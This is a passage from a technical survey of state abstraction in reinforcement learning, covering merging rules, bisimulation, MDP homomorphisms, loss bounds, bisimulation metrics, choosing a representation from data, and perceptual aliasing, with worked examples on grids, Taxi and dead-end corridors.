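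In a second version of the example, action a also gives a reward of 1 in s2, with everything else unchanged. The best-value rule now allows the merge, because a is the best action in both states and has the same value, 1, in each. The merged model gives the correct values of 0.9 for L and 1.0 for R. But b is still worth 0 in s1 and −1 in s2, so no single value for b in z is correct for both. Q-learning's estimate for b depends on how often the agent tries b in each state. The estimate is near 0 while the agent mostly chooses L, and falls toward −1 as the agent switches to R.

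If the agent's behaviour keeps changing, this estimate may never settle. If the agent follows a fixed policy while it collects experience, the proportions settle and so does the estimate. In both cases b looks worse than a, so the agent still learns which action is best. This is the pattern in Walsh and colleagues' results:

| Rule | Best policy of the merged model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Optimal | Converges, optimal policy |
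| All-policies | Optimal | Converges, optimal policy |
| Q* | Optimal | Converges, optimal policy |
| Best-value | Optimal | May converge only if the behaviour policy is fixed, optimal policy either way |
| Best-action | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

As usual for Q-learning, convergence also requires that the agent visit every state-action pair infinitely often and that the step size shrink at a suitable rate. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) states these conditions for the Q* rule and shows that its abstraction for robot manipulation meets that rule, so the convergence result applies to it.

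*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses optimistic learners, which try actions they know little about because they assume those actions are good. If φ meets the model rule and the learner knows the rewards of the merged problem, the guarantees on how much experience it needs still hold with the number of abstract states in place of the number of raw states.

### Finding the merges with bisimulation

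The model rule is also called bisimulation, an older term from the study of concurrent computer processes. There, two states are bisimilar if each can match the other's transitions and the resulting states are also bisimilar. Givan, Dean and Greig applied the idea to MDPs and added the condition that rewards match.

The definition is circular, because two states count as equivalent if they lead to equivalent states. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, deal with this by starting with very few groups and splitting them only when necessary. Suppose the hallway is three cells wide and four long, and the only reward is 1 for stepping out of the exit beyond the fourth row.

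1. Group the cells by reward. The three cells in row 4 form one group because stepping forward pays 1 there, and the other nine cells form a second group.
2. Check whether the cells in each group lead to the same groups. A step forward from row 3 leads to the row 4 group, while a step forward from rows 1 and 2 stays among the nine, so row 3 becomes its own group.
3. Check again. Row 2 now leads to the row 3 group and row 1 doesn't, so they separate too.

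After that, all cells in a group lead to the same groups under every action, and the algorithm stops with four abstract states instead of 12. No smaller merged problem can meet the model rule, because every split was unavoidable.

The algorithm needs the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Exact matches are also rare. Congeduti and Oliehoek, in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, note that most real problems contain few or no identical states, so exact merging barely shrinks them. Allowing small differences makes the computation harder. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, show that a program can decide in polynomial time whether two MDPs are equivalent, but that finding the smallest approximately equivalent one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm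 solves it efficiently in every case. (The next section covers how much approximate merging can cost.)

An exact merge preserves the best policy and other properties, including value functions, bisimulation relations and safety conditions. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) uses a general mathematical theory of state machines to prove which properties carry over between a system and its merged version. Previously, researchers often proved such results separately for each new variant.

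In this framework, merged states must produce the same output, and whoever specifies the system chooses what the output includes. That choice affects which safety conditions an engineer can check with the merged model. If the vacuuming robot's output includes whether someone is in the room, the engineer can check that the robot never vacuums around people. If the output is only a reward computed from dirt, φ may merge occupied and empty rooms, and the engineer then can't check this condition because the merged model doesn't record whether a room is occupied.

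### Mirror images

The five rules compare the same action in both states, so they miss symmetries. For example, an agent can move north, south, east or west in a 3 × 3 grid with the goal in the north-east corner. Cell A is just west of the goal and cell B is just south of it. The two are mirror images, but going east from A reaches the goal, while going east from B hits a wall. Under the model rule, φ can't merge A and B, or any other cells in this grid.

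Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, solve this problem by translating actions as well as states. An MDP homomorphism consists of a map φ for states and, for each state s, a map g_s for the actions available there. The merged problem, with transitions T′ and rewards R′, must satisfy

$$T'(\varphi(s')\mid \varphi(s),g_s(a))=\sum_{s'':\,\varphi(s'')=\varphi(s')}T(s''\mid s,a),\qquad R'(\varphi(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a).$$

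If every g_s leaves the actions unchanged, this is the model rule. In the grid, φ can merge each cell with its mirror image if g_s swaps east with north and west with south for one cell in each pair. Going north from B then counts as the same action as going east from A.

A cell on the diagonal is its own mirror image, so north and east are equivalent there, as are south and west. Excluding the goal, the original grid has eight cells with four actions each, or 32 state-action pairs. The merged grid has three mirrored pairs of cells with four actions each and two diagonal cells with two actions each, or 16 state-action pairs.

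After solving the smaller problem, the agent has to translate the solution back to the original problem, which Ravindran and Barto call lifting. If the solution's action for the merged cell {A, B} is "east", the agent goes east in A and north in B. If one abstract action stands for several real ones, the lifted policy divides the probability equally among them, so on the diagonal the agent goes north half the time and east half the time. An optimal policy of the merged problem lifts to an optimal policy of the original.

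*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the approach to merged problems that aren't Markov and proves limits on how much performance the agent can lose.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, relax the requirement that merged states behave alike. They give each abstract state u a fixed probability distribution over raw states, ν(s | u), and write these distributions as the rows of a matrix P_ν. For a policy π in the original problem and a matching policy μ in the merged one, they require

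$$P_U^{\mu}P_{\nu}=P_{\nu}P_S^{\pi},\qquad R_U=P_{\nu}R_S^{\pi},$$

where P_S^π and P_U^μ contain the transition probabilities under those policies, and R_S^π and R_U contain the expected rewards. The first equation means that drawing a raw state from ν and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step in the merged problem and then drawing a raw state. In other words, the weights are still correct after every step. The value of an abstract state is then the ν-weighted average of the values of its raw states. If every policy in the original problem has a match of this kind, the best policies of the two problems correspond.

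Zhao and colleagues call their condition strictly weaker than the one for MDP homomorphisms. It allows merged states to differ in reward, but it is more demanding in that whether it holds can depend on how the agent acts. The hallway meets the model rule whatever the agent does, but an agent that always drifts left changes the proportions within each row and breaks the first equation.

### Ignoring a variable in the Taxi problem

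Engineers rarely choose which individual states to merge. More often they ask whether the agent can do without a variable, such as the wall colour. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable policy irrelevant in a state s if some action is best whatever value the variable takes. If [s] is the set of states that differ from s only in the variable in question, the condition is

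$$\exists a\;\;\forall s'\in[s]\;\;\forall a':\quad Q^{*}(s',a)\ge Q^{*}(s',a').$$

This is the best-action rule applied to a variable. If an agent can ignore a group of variables, it can also ignore each one separately, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the robot can drop its Celsius or its Fahrenheit reading, but perhaps not both.

Jong and Stone test the condition on the Taxi problem, a standard benchmark in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and the destination, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger. The destination should not affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi.

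A program can't discover that the destination is irrelevant just by comparing learned Q-values, because they contain random errors. When two actions are equally good, one will look slightly better by chance, and it may be a different one for each destination. Jong and Stone therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and used a statistical test to check whether the data ruled out one action being best for every destination. If the test gave a value below 0.05, they concluded that the destination was relevant.

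While the passenger was waiting at the upper-left landmark, the destination tested as irrelevant wherever the taxi was. Once the passenger was on board, it tested as relevant in every cell except four at the bottom of the grid, where driving north is a best action whatever the destination.

A simple learning program then turned test results from 20 journeys into general rules. One correct rule was that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi. Another rule was that the taxi's north–south position doesn't matter when it is carrying a passenger in the rightmost column, since driving west is usually best there. This is wrong if the passenger is going to the landmark in the upper-right corner.

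Even a correct rule of this type can be unsafe to use. The destination affects the length of the remaining journey, so states with different destinations have different values, and merging them meets only the best-action rule. This is harmless in the Taxi problem because nothing the taxi does before the pickup affects where the passenger wants to go. In the example with L and R, by contrast, the agent's first action determined which of the merged states it entered. Jong and Stone give a similar example in which merging leads Q-learning to the wrong policy.

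One solution is to merge states only inside an option, a multi-step action with its own policy. The agent sees the full state when it decides whether to start the option, but the option's policy ignores a variable judged irrelevant. If ignoring the variable is a mistake, the agent can learn not to use that option. As a safeguard, each option also has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step.

Jong and Stone tested these options on 10 × 10 Taxi grids with randomly placed walls. Agents with the options reached an optimal policy much faster than agents with only the basic actions, even though they had to learn the values in the options' smaller tables as well as those in the full table.

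*State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* had also used Taxi, but Dietterich wrote the structure by hand. His agent splits the job into fetching the passenger and delivering the passenger, which both use a navigation subtask. Navigation needs only the taxi's position and its destination. Plain Q-learning needs 500 × 6 = 3,000 values for this problem. The split version needs 14,000 if every subtask receives the full state, but only 632 if each subtask merges states that differ only in details it doesn't need. In his experiments, the split version learned much faster than plain Q-learning with these merges, but more slowly without them.

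### The guarantee covers one task

All of these results assume a fixed reward function and fixed dynamics. Suppose the vacuuming robot's reward depends only on dirt, and people in the room don't affect how it moves or cleans. Occupied and empty rooms then meet the model rule, so φ can merge them and the agent can still learn the best policy for that reward. If the designer later adds the penalty for disturbing someone, the best action differs between the two, so even the loosest rule no longer allows the merge. An engineer who changes the reward has to check φ again.

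A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. The cells in one row of the hallway are equivalent only if the floor is the same all the way across. If the agent slips on a wet patch on the right, its sideways position starts to matter.

The three rules based on Q* also depend on the discount factor. States p and q were both worth 0.9 because p gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and q gives a reward of 1 one step later, discounted by 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95, q is worth 0.95, so the Q* rule no longer allows merging them. One of Dietterich's five conditions for safe merging also holds only without discounting. It relies on the taxi always ending up at the passenger's location after fetching the passenger, wherever it started. With discounting, the starting point matters because it affects how long the trip takes.

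Another practical problem with the looser rules is that checking them requires Q*, and an engineer who knows Q* has already solved the task. Walsh and colleagues argue that the effort can still be worthwhile across a family of related tasks. Their method solves several sample tasks, finds the variables that each one needs under the chosen rule, and keeps every variable that at least one task needs. The agent then learns new tasks with only those variables. The guarantees carry over if the sample is large enough, but an unusual task may need a variable that none of the sample tasks needed.

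*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* accounts for uncertainty about which tasks the agent will face by defining abstractions whose guarantees hold with respect to a distribution of tasks. The designer therefore has to specify which tasks are likely.

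## How much is lost when the merged states are only similar?

Exact matches between states are fragile. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) points out that a model's probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, and a tiny change in one estimate can make two equivalent states look different. Exact matches are also rare. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) applied the model rule to three standard benchmark tasks, and none of them shrank.

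Engineers can instead merge states that differ by no more than some tolerance ε. This usually makes the problem much smaller, but the agent may lose some reward.

### How small errors add up

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on this loss for four approximate rules. The approximate Q* rule lets φ merge two states if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The approximate model rule allows a difference of up to ε in expected reward and in the probability of reaching each abstract state. The multinomial rule instead compares each action's Q* value divided by the sum over all actions, and the Boltzmann rule does the same with exponentials of the Q* values. Both of these rules also assume that the sums differ by at most kε between merged states, for some constant k.

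In each case the agent finds the best policy of the merged model and follows it in the original problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are n raw states and m actions, the loss from any starting state is at most:

| Approximate rule | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Q* | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| Model | 2ε [1 + γ(n − 1)] / (1 − γ)³ |
| Multinomial | 2ε [m / (1 − γ) + k] / (1 − γ)² |
| Boltzmann | 2ε [m / (1 − γ) + εk + k] / (1 − γ)² |

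The proof for the Q* rule has three steps. For example, suppose that ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, and that vacuuming an almost clean room earns 0.01 and leaves it clean. Vacuuming a clean room earns nothing. The Q* values of the two states differ by at most 0.01, so φ may merge them.

1. Averaging over merged states adds an error of at most ε at each step, and later errors are discounted. If δ is the largest error in the merged model's Q-values, then δ ≤ ε + γδ, so δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ). The example reaches this limit if the model's weights come only from almost clean rooms. The model then predicts a reward of 0.01 at every step forever, worth 0.1 in total, although a clean room is worth 0.
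2. The model can overrate the action it recommends by ε / (1 − γ) and underrate the best action by the same amount. A single choice can therefore cost up to 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2.
3. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², or 2.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 1 / (1 − γ) = 10, so the agent loses at most a fifth of that. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 200, which is more than the maximum return of 100 and so guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ) / 2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

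The model rule is the strictest of the exact rules, but its approximate version has a much weaker guarantee for the same ε. With 100 raw states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound on lost value is about 1,800, even though the most that can be lost is 10. The bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00006. The guarantee is weaker because ε limits the differences in a single step, whereas in the Q* rule it limits the difference in long-run value. The proof allows an error of ε in the probability of reaching every abstract state, and assumes that each error reduces value as much as possible.

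### What a worst-case bound is good for

Abel and colleagues also measured the actual loss from the Q* rule on five small problems. With their γ of 0.95, the maximum possible loss is 20, and the bound stops being informative at ε = 0.025. They solved each problem before merging states with similar Q* values, so the experiments show how much merging was possible but not how much work it would save.

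In a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide, with rewards only at the top, exact merging alone reduced 40 states to 10 without any loss. In a ten-state chain, raising ε reduced the number of states further, again without loss, and in a grid with mines the loss was very small. In the Taxi problem, little changed until ε reached about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, the number of states fell and the agent still lost nothing, although the bound on the loss was 16 to 20 out of 20. Beyond 0.025, performance dropped sharply.

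The fifth problem had 100 states with random transitions. No two states had identical Q* values, so exact merging removed none. As ε increased, the number of states and the agent's performance both declined gradually. Abel and colleagues attribute the contrast with Taxi to the number of good policies. In Taxi, an agent that can't tell where to take the passenger may earn no reward, whereas the random problem has many policies that are almost as good as the best one.

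The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in a particular problem. It must hold for every problem and every choice of weights, including unlucky combinations like the clean room above. Some problems come close to this kind of limit. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* bounds the value lost per episode when an agent treats merged states as one, and proves that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. A much better guarantee would need further assumptions about the task.

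Halving the tolerance ε halves the worst-case bound, but raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100. An engineer who wants an agent to look further ahead therefore needs a much finer state representation to keep the same guarantee.

Bounds can also help decide where to add detail. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) divides the loss into two parts. One comes from giving all states in a region the same value, and the other from making the agent act the same way in all of them. Its algorithm estimates the loss from a computable bound and splits or merges regions to reduce it. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends an older bound to soft aggregation, in which a raw state can belong partly to several groups. For example, a battery charge of 25 per cent could count as half "low" and half "medium".

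### A distance between states

Instead of asking whether two states are equivalent, Ferns and colleagues measure how far they are from being equivalent. Their bisimulation metric is a graded version of the model rule. In the form that Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use, the distance between two states is

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Bigl\{|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\bigl(T(\cdot\mid s_1,a),T(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

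The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second, W_d, measures the difference in where the action leads. One set of transition probabilities can be turned into the other by moving probability between states. Each move counts as the amount moved times the distance between the two states, and W_d is the smallest possible total.

A version of Ferns and colleagues' example has only one action. State v gives a reward of 1 and leads to state u, which gives 0 forever. State s leads to v with probability 0.50 and state t leads to v with probability 0.51; otherwise, both lead to u. The model rule keeps s and t separate, however small the difference in probability. The distance between u and v is 1, because their rewards differ by 1 and both lead to u. Matching s to t means moving 0.01 of probability across that distance, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between s and t is 0.9 × 0.01 ×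 1 = 0.009. An engineer who sets a tolerance of 0.01 could merge them.

Like the model rule, this definition is circular, so a program can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly, getting closer to the correct values each time. The final distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. Computing the metric takes far more computation than finding exact matches. Doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by at most eight for the exact method and by more than sixteen for the metric.

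Ferns and colleagues also describe a metric that is faster to compute. It first finds the exact bisimulation groups and then compares the probabilities of reaching each group, treating any two groups as completely different. If s always leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and t always leads to one that gives 0.99, this metric assigns the two destinations the maximum distance, while the difference under W_d is only 0.01.

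The metric is useful because the difference between the optimal values of two states is never larger than the distance between them. In the example, s has a value of 0.45 and t has a value of 0.459, and the difference of 0.009 equals the distance. But states with equal values can be far apart. In the previous section, state p gave a reward of 0.9 immediately and state q led to a reward of 1 one step later, so both had a value of 0.9. Their distance is 1.8, because their immediate rewards differ by 0.9 and the distance between their next states is 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The metric adds these two differences, even though they cancel out when the values are calculated.

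The maximum over actions has a similar effect, because two states can be far apart on account of an action that no sensible agent would take. Tao and colleagues add that guarantees based on the metric become loose when the discount factor is large. They extend the metric to states in two different MDPs, so they can compare the original problem directly with the merged one. They prove that this gives tighter bounds on the error from merging. (A later section covers neural networks trained with bisimulation metrics.)

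### Similar values without the Markov property

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that merged states don't need similar transitions if their Q* values are similar. The limit on the loss is the same, 2ε / (1 − γ)², even if the merged process isn't approximately Markov. The original process doesn't have to be Markov either, so φ can merge whole histories of observations and actions.

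His example has four raw states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and φ keeps only the second digit. State 00 leads to a state ending in 0 half the time, whereas state 10 always leads to one ending in 1. The next abstract state therefore depends on the first digit, which φ discards. States ending in 1 have higher values, but 00 gives a small immediate reward that exactly offsets its less favorable transitions. With γ = 0.9, that reward is about 0.24, and 00 and 10 both have a value of about 4.74.

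The merged model's transition probabilities are wrong for at least one of these states, but its values are correct for both. An engineer who only wants a good policy therefore doesn't have to reject a φ for breaking the Markov property, but one who wants to predict what will happen next does.

As in the earlier example with L and R, sharing a best action isn't enough. Hutter's counterexample has two raw states, 0 and 1, and two actions:

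| | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| Action β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so α is the best action in both states. When φ merges the two states, each action's value in the merged model is the average reward an agent earns by always choosing it. Always choosing α keeps the agent in state 0, where it earns 1/6 per step. Always choosing β puts the agent in each state half the time and earns it an average of 1/4 per step. β therefore has the higher value in the merged model even though it is worse in both states, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

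The counterexample doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, because the two states have very different optimal values, 1/6 and 1. Hutter leaves open an intermediate case, in which merged states share a best action and their optimal values differ by at most ε. If ε is zero, this is the best-value rule and the resulting policy is optimal. For larger ε, he could bound the error in the estimated state values but couldn't show that the policy is nearly optimal.

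His theorem also limits how many abstract states any problem needs. Suppose φ rounds every Q* value down to a multiple of ε and merges all histories with the same rounded values. If the agent may lose at most ε′, the number of abstract states is at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{m},$$

where m is again the number of actions. The size of the original problem doesn't appear in this formula, so the limit is the same for a small grid and for a robot with a camera. It can still be very large. With γ = 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 out of 10, it is 9 million for two actions and 81 trillion for four.

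Building this φ requires Q*, as does checking the looser exact rules, so Hutter sees the practical value in searching for φ instead. A program can search many candidate representations for one that preserves the Q* values and ignore whether the merged process is Markov.

### How much detail the data can support

So far we have assumed that the merged model is an accurate average over the states it merges. In practice, an agent has to estimate that average from limited experience. Merging then has an advantage as well as a drawback, because the agent can pool samples from the merged states.

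Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put both effects into one bound. The agent builds a merged model from a fixed set of data and follows the model's best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, its loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Biggl(\underbrace{\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2c}\ln\frac{2xm}{\delta}}}_{\text{estimation error}}\Biggr).$$

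Here ε_R is the largest difference between a raw state's expected reward and the average for its group, and ε_T is the corresponding difference in transition probabilities. There are x abstract states and m actions, and c is the smallest number of samples for any state-action pair. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error.

Suppose an engineer can choose between a fine representation with 100 abstract states and a coarse one with 10. The fine one is exact, while the coarse one has an approximation error of 0.1. There are four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, and the samples are spread evenly. The terms in brackets then add up as follows:

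| Samples | Coarse: approximation + estimation | Fine: estimation only |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.10 + 0.61 = 0.71 | 2.20 |
| 4 million | 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 40 million | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.07 |

The coarse representation has the lower total up to about 10 million samples, and the fine one has the lower total after that. The totals must still be multiplied by 200, so even the smallest gives a loss bound of about 14, when the largest possible loss is 10. None of the six values therefore guarantees anything on its own. Jiang and colleagues use the bound as a stand-in for the real loss when they compare representations, a common approach in machine learning. In a given task, the fine representation could become better at a very different number of samples.

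The engineer usually doesn't know the approximation error, so Jiang and colleagues propose a statistical test for choosing between a coarse and a fine representation. It starts with the Q-values from the coarse model and updates each one once, using the same data grouped by the fine representation. If any value changes by at least twice the fine representation's estimation error, the difference is unlikely to be noise, and the algorithm chooses the fine representation. Otherwise it keeps the coarse one. They prove that the resulting bound on the loss is within a factor proportional to 1 / (1 − γ) of the better of the two representations' bounds.

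With more than two candidates, the algorithm compares them in order from coarse to fine. This only works if each candidate splits the groups of the one before it, for example by adding a feature, so the algorithm can't choose between a representation with only the battery level and one with only the robot's position. Jiang and colleagues don't report any experiments.

An engineer could instead use a second set of recorded data to estimate how well each candidate's policy would have done. One standard method, importance sampling, can only use recordings in which every action matches the policy's choice. If the recorded agent chose randomly among four actions, a ten-step recording matches with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so this method is practical only for short tasks.

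### Adding detail during learning

Jiang and colleagues choose one representation for a fixed set of data. Rosas instead lets the agent begin with a coarse representation and change it as it learns. He proves that the error in its estimated state values is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\bigr).$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the merged problem. The abstraction error measures how different the merged states are, using a type of bisimulation metric. While the learning error is larger, more practice with the current representation helps. Once the two errors are about equal, further practice helps little, so the agent switches to a finer representation.

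To produce representations at different levels of detail, Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. His method minimises

$$I_{\text{states}}+\lambda\,I_{\text{actions}}+\beta D,$$

where the first two terms are the amounts of information kept about states and actions, and D is the average distance between a state-action pair and the one that represents it. A small β gives a coarse representation, and raising β adds detail. The method also compresses actions, as MDP homomorphisms do.

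Rosas tested the method on three tasks: Four Rooms, in which the agent moves between connected rooms; Taxi; and DoorKey, in which it has to fetch a key to open a door. The table shows how much of the original set of state-action pairs remained, measured by information kept. For Rosas's method, the table uses the first representation that led to an optimal policy.

| Task | State-action pairs | Exact model rule | Exact MDP homomorphism | Rosas's method |
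|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

This method kept less information than the exact methods because it doesn't have to preserve the value of every action, as long as the policy is good. In Four Rooms it kept 37 per cent of the state information and 86 per cent of the action information. In Taxi it kept 67 per cent of the state information but only 24 per cent of the action information, probably because picking up and putting down the passenger only matter in a few situations. The coarsest representations worked badly in Taxi, and performance only improved once the method had added a lot of detail.

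Rosas ran another test on a ring of N computers, which has 2ᴺ states. The agent can restart one machine at a time, and a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. As N rose from 2 to 7, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to earn 99 per cent of the reward available with full detail. The representations mostly recorded how many machines had failed and which failures were next to each other.

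All of these problems are small enough for a table, and the percentages for the first three tasks depend on knowing when the policy has become optimal. An agent facing a new task wouldn't know this, so it would have to stop at a chosen error tolerance or when it ran out of time or memory. It would also have to estimate both errors from its own experience, which Rosas leaves to future work.

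## What goes wrong when the representation hides something the agent needs?

The bounds in the previous section limit the loss when merged states are similar. If φ merges states that need different actions, a problem called aliasing, the loss can be much larger, and more training doesn't reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but its camera image is the same either way.

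*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" with a simulated robot that moves blocks. The robot has two markers, each pointing at one object, and it receives 20 bits that mostly describe the marked objects. If the markers point at similar blocks, two different arrangements produce the same 20 bits.

### Two dead ends

Suppose a corridor has three cells, with the goal in the middle, dead end A on the left and dead end B on the right. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability and can't tell them apart. Moving to the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving the other way leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

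| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always moves the same way | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Flips a coin at every step | V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9V, so V ≈ 0.91 |
| Remembers its last move and reverses if it failed | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 |
| Knows where it is | 1 |

The coin flip is the best an agent without memory can do here. Some randomness helps even if the agent starts in A 90 per cent of the time. Always moving right then earns 0.9, while moving right 80 per cent of the time earns about 0.95, because the agent eventually gets out of B.

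When the agent receives the full state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved that aliasing, where different states look the same to the agent, removes this guarantee and that the resulting loss of reward can be arbitrarily large. Their example has two states that look the same. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it in place. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that knows its state gets a discounted return of 10. Always choosing the same action returns at best 1 − 9 = −8, and choosing at random with equal probability returns 0 on average. Alternating between the actions returns at least −1 + 9 = 8, but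 requires the agent to remember which action it took last. The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to R.

Aliasing also makes it harder to define the best policy. In a fully observed problem, one policy is best from every state. In the corridor, moving right more often helps an agent that starts at A and hurts one that starts at B, so the best policy depends on how much weight each starting point gets. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by their average reward per step instead of their discounted reward.

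Q-learning handles the corridor badly. If the agent explores at random, both actions end up with a Q-value of 0.91. Once exploration stops, the agent always picks whichever action happens to have the higher Q-value, which earns only 0.5. This failure may not show up during training, because each failed move lowers that action's Q-value until the other one overtakes it and the agent gets out of the dead end. With learning switched off, the agent stays there forever in half of all episodes.

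As with the best-action rule earlier, merging states can disrupt learning even when they share a best action. In an example by Whitehead and Ballard, seven cells in a row, numbered 0 to 6, lead to a goal on the right, and φ merges cells 2 and 5. Moving right is best everywhere, but cell 5 is much closer to the goal, so the merged state gets a value between those of the two cells. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, if the agent always moves right, one-step learning gives the merged state a value of 0.71 and cell 4 a value of 0.64. From cell 3, going back to cell 2 therefore looks better than going on to cell 4. The agent starts turning back, so it mostly encounters the merged state as cell 2, and the merged state's value falls again. Whitehead and Ballard report that the policy never settles.

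### Why the usual guarantees fail

In the example by Vereecken and colleagues from the first section, action a in the merged state leads to state 3 if the agent's previous action was a, and to state 4 if it was b. Suppose the agent has always started with a. After 100 visits to the merged state, it has counted 100 transitions to state 3 and none to state 4, so its estimate that a leads to state 3 looks almost certain. But the estimate is completely wrong the first time the agent starts with b, because a then leads to state 4.

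Proofs that an algorithm learns efficiently usually depend on such counts approaching the true probabilities. With x states and N samples of one action in one state, a standard inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more, summed over all next states, to

$$(2^{x}-2)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This inequality requires the samples to be independent draws from a single distribution. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) shows that merging states can violate both conditions.

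Their example has four states and one action. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.6 and to state 4 with probability 0.4. For state 2, these probabilities are reversed. State 3 always leads back to state 1, and state 4 back to state 2. φ merges states 1 and 2, and the agent starts in state 1. Its first exit from the merged state leads to state 3 with probability 0.6, and its second does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two exits were independent samples, both would lead to state 3 with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because an exit to state 3 returns the agent to state 1, where the same exit is again more likely.

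Even without merging, samples from a single run aren't fully independent, but the inequality still holds because every sample from a given state has the same distribution. With merging, the samples from a merged state come from different raw states, and earlier samples affect which ones. The bound by Jiang and colleagues in the previous section also assumes independent samples, so it doesn't directly cover data from one continuous run. A simulator that lets the agent draw independent samples avoids the problem, but a robot learning in a real kitchen can't collect data that way.

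Starre and colleagues recover a guarantee by comparing the estimate with something else. The merged state has no single set of true probabilities, but each sample came from a particular raw state that does. Averaging those probabilities over all the agent's visits gives a target that changes with its behaviour. Whatever happened earlier, each sample differs from the probabilities of its own raw state by zero on average. Mathematicians call a sequence of such differences a martingale difference sequence, and they can bound its sum without assuming independence. With x abstract states, the chance that the estimate is more than ε from the target is at most

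$$2^{x}\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The new inequality requires about four times as many samples as the standard one. For ten abstract states, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it requires about 7,900 samples for each state and action, compared with about 2,000.

The result only shows that the model accurately describes the agent's past visits. The model is useful for choosing future actions if the merged states are similar, because the target then hardly changes when the agent's behaviour changes. Starre and colleagues therefore assume the approximate model rule. They apply their result to R-MAX, an algorithm that treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it gave the maximum reward. With merged states, R-MAX still gets close to the best average reward, and the number of steps it needs depends on the number of abstract states instead of raw states.

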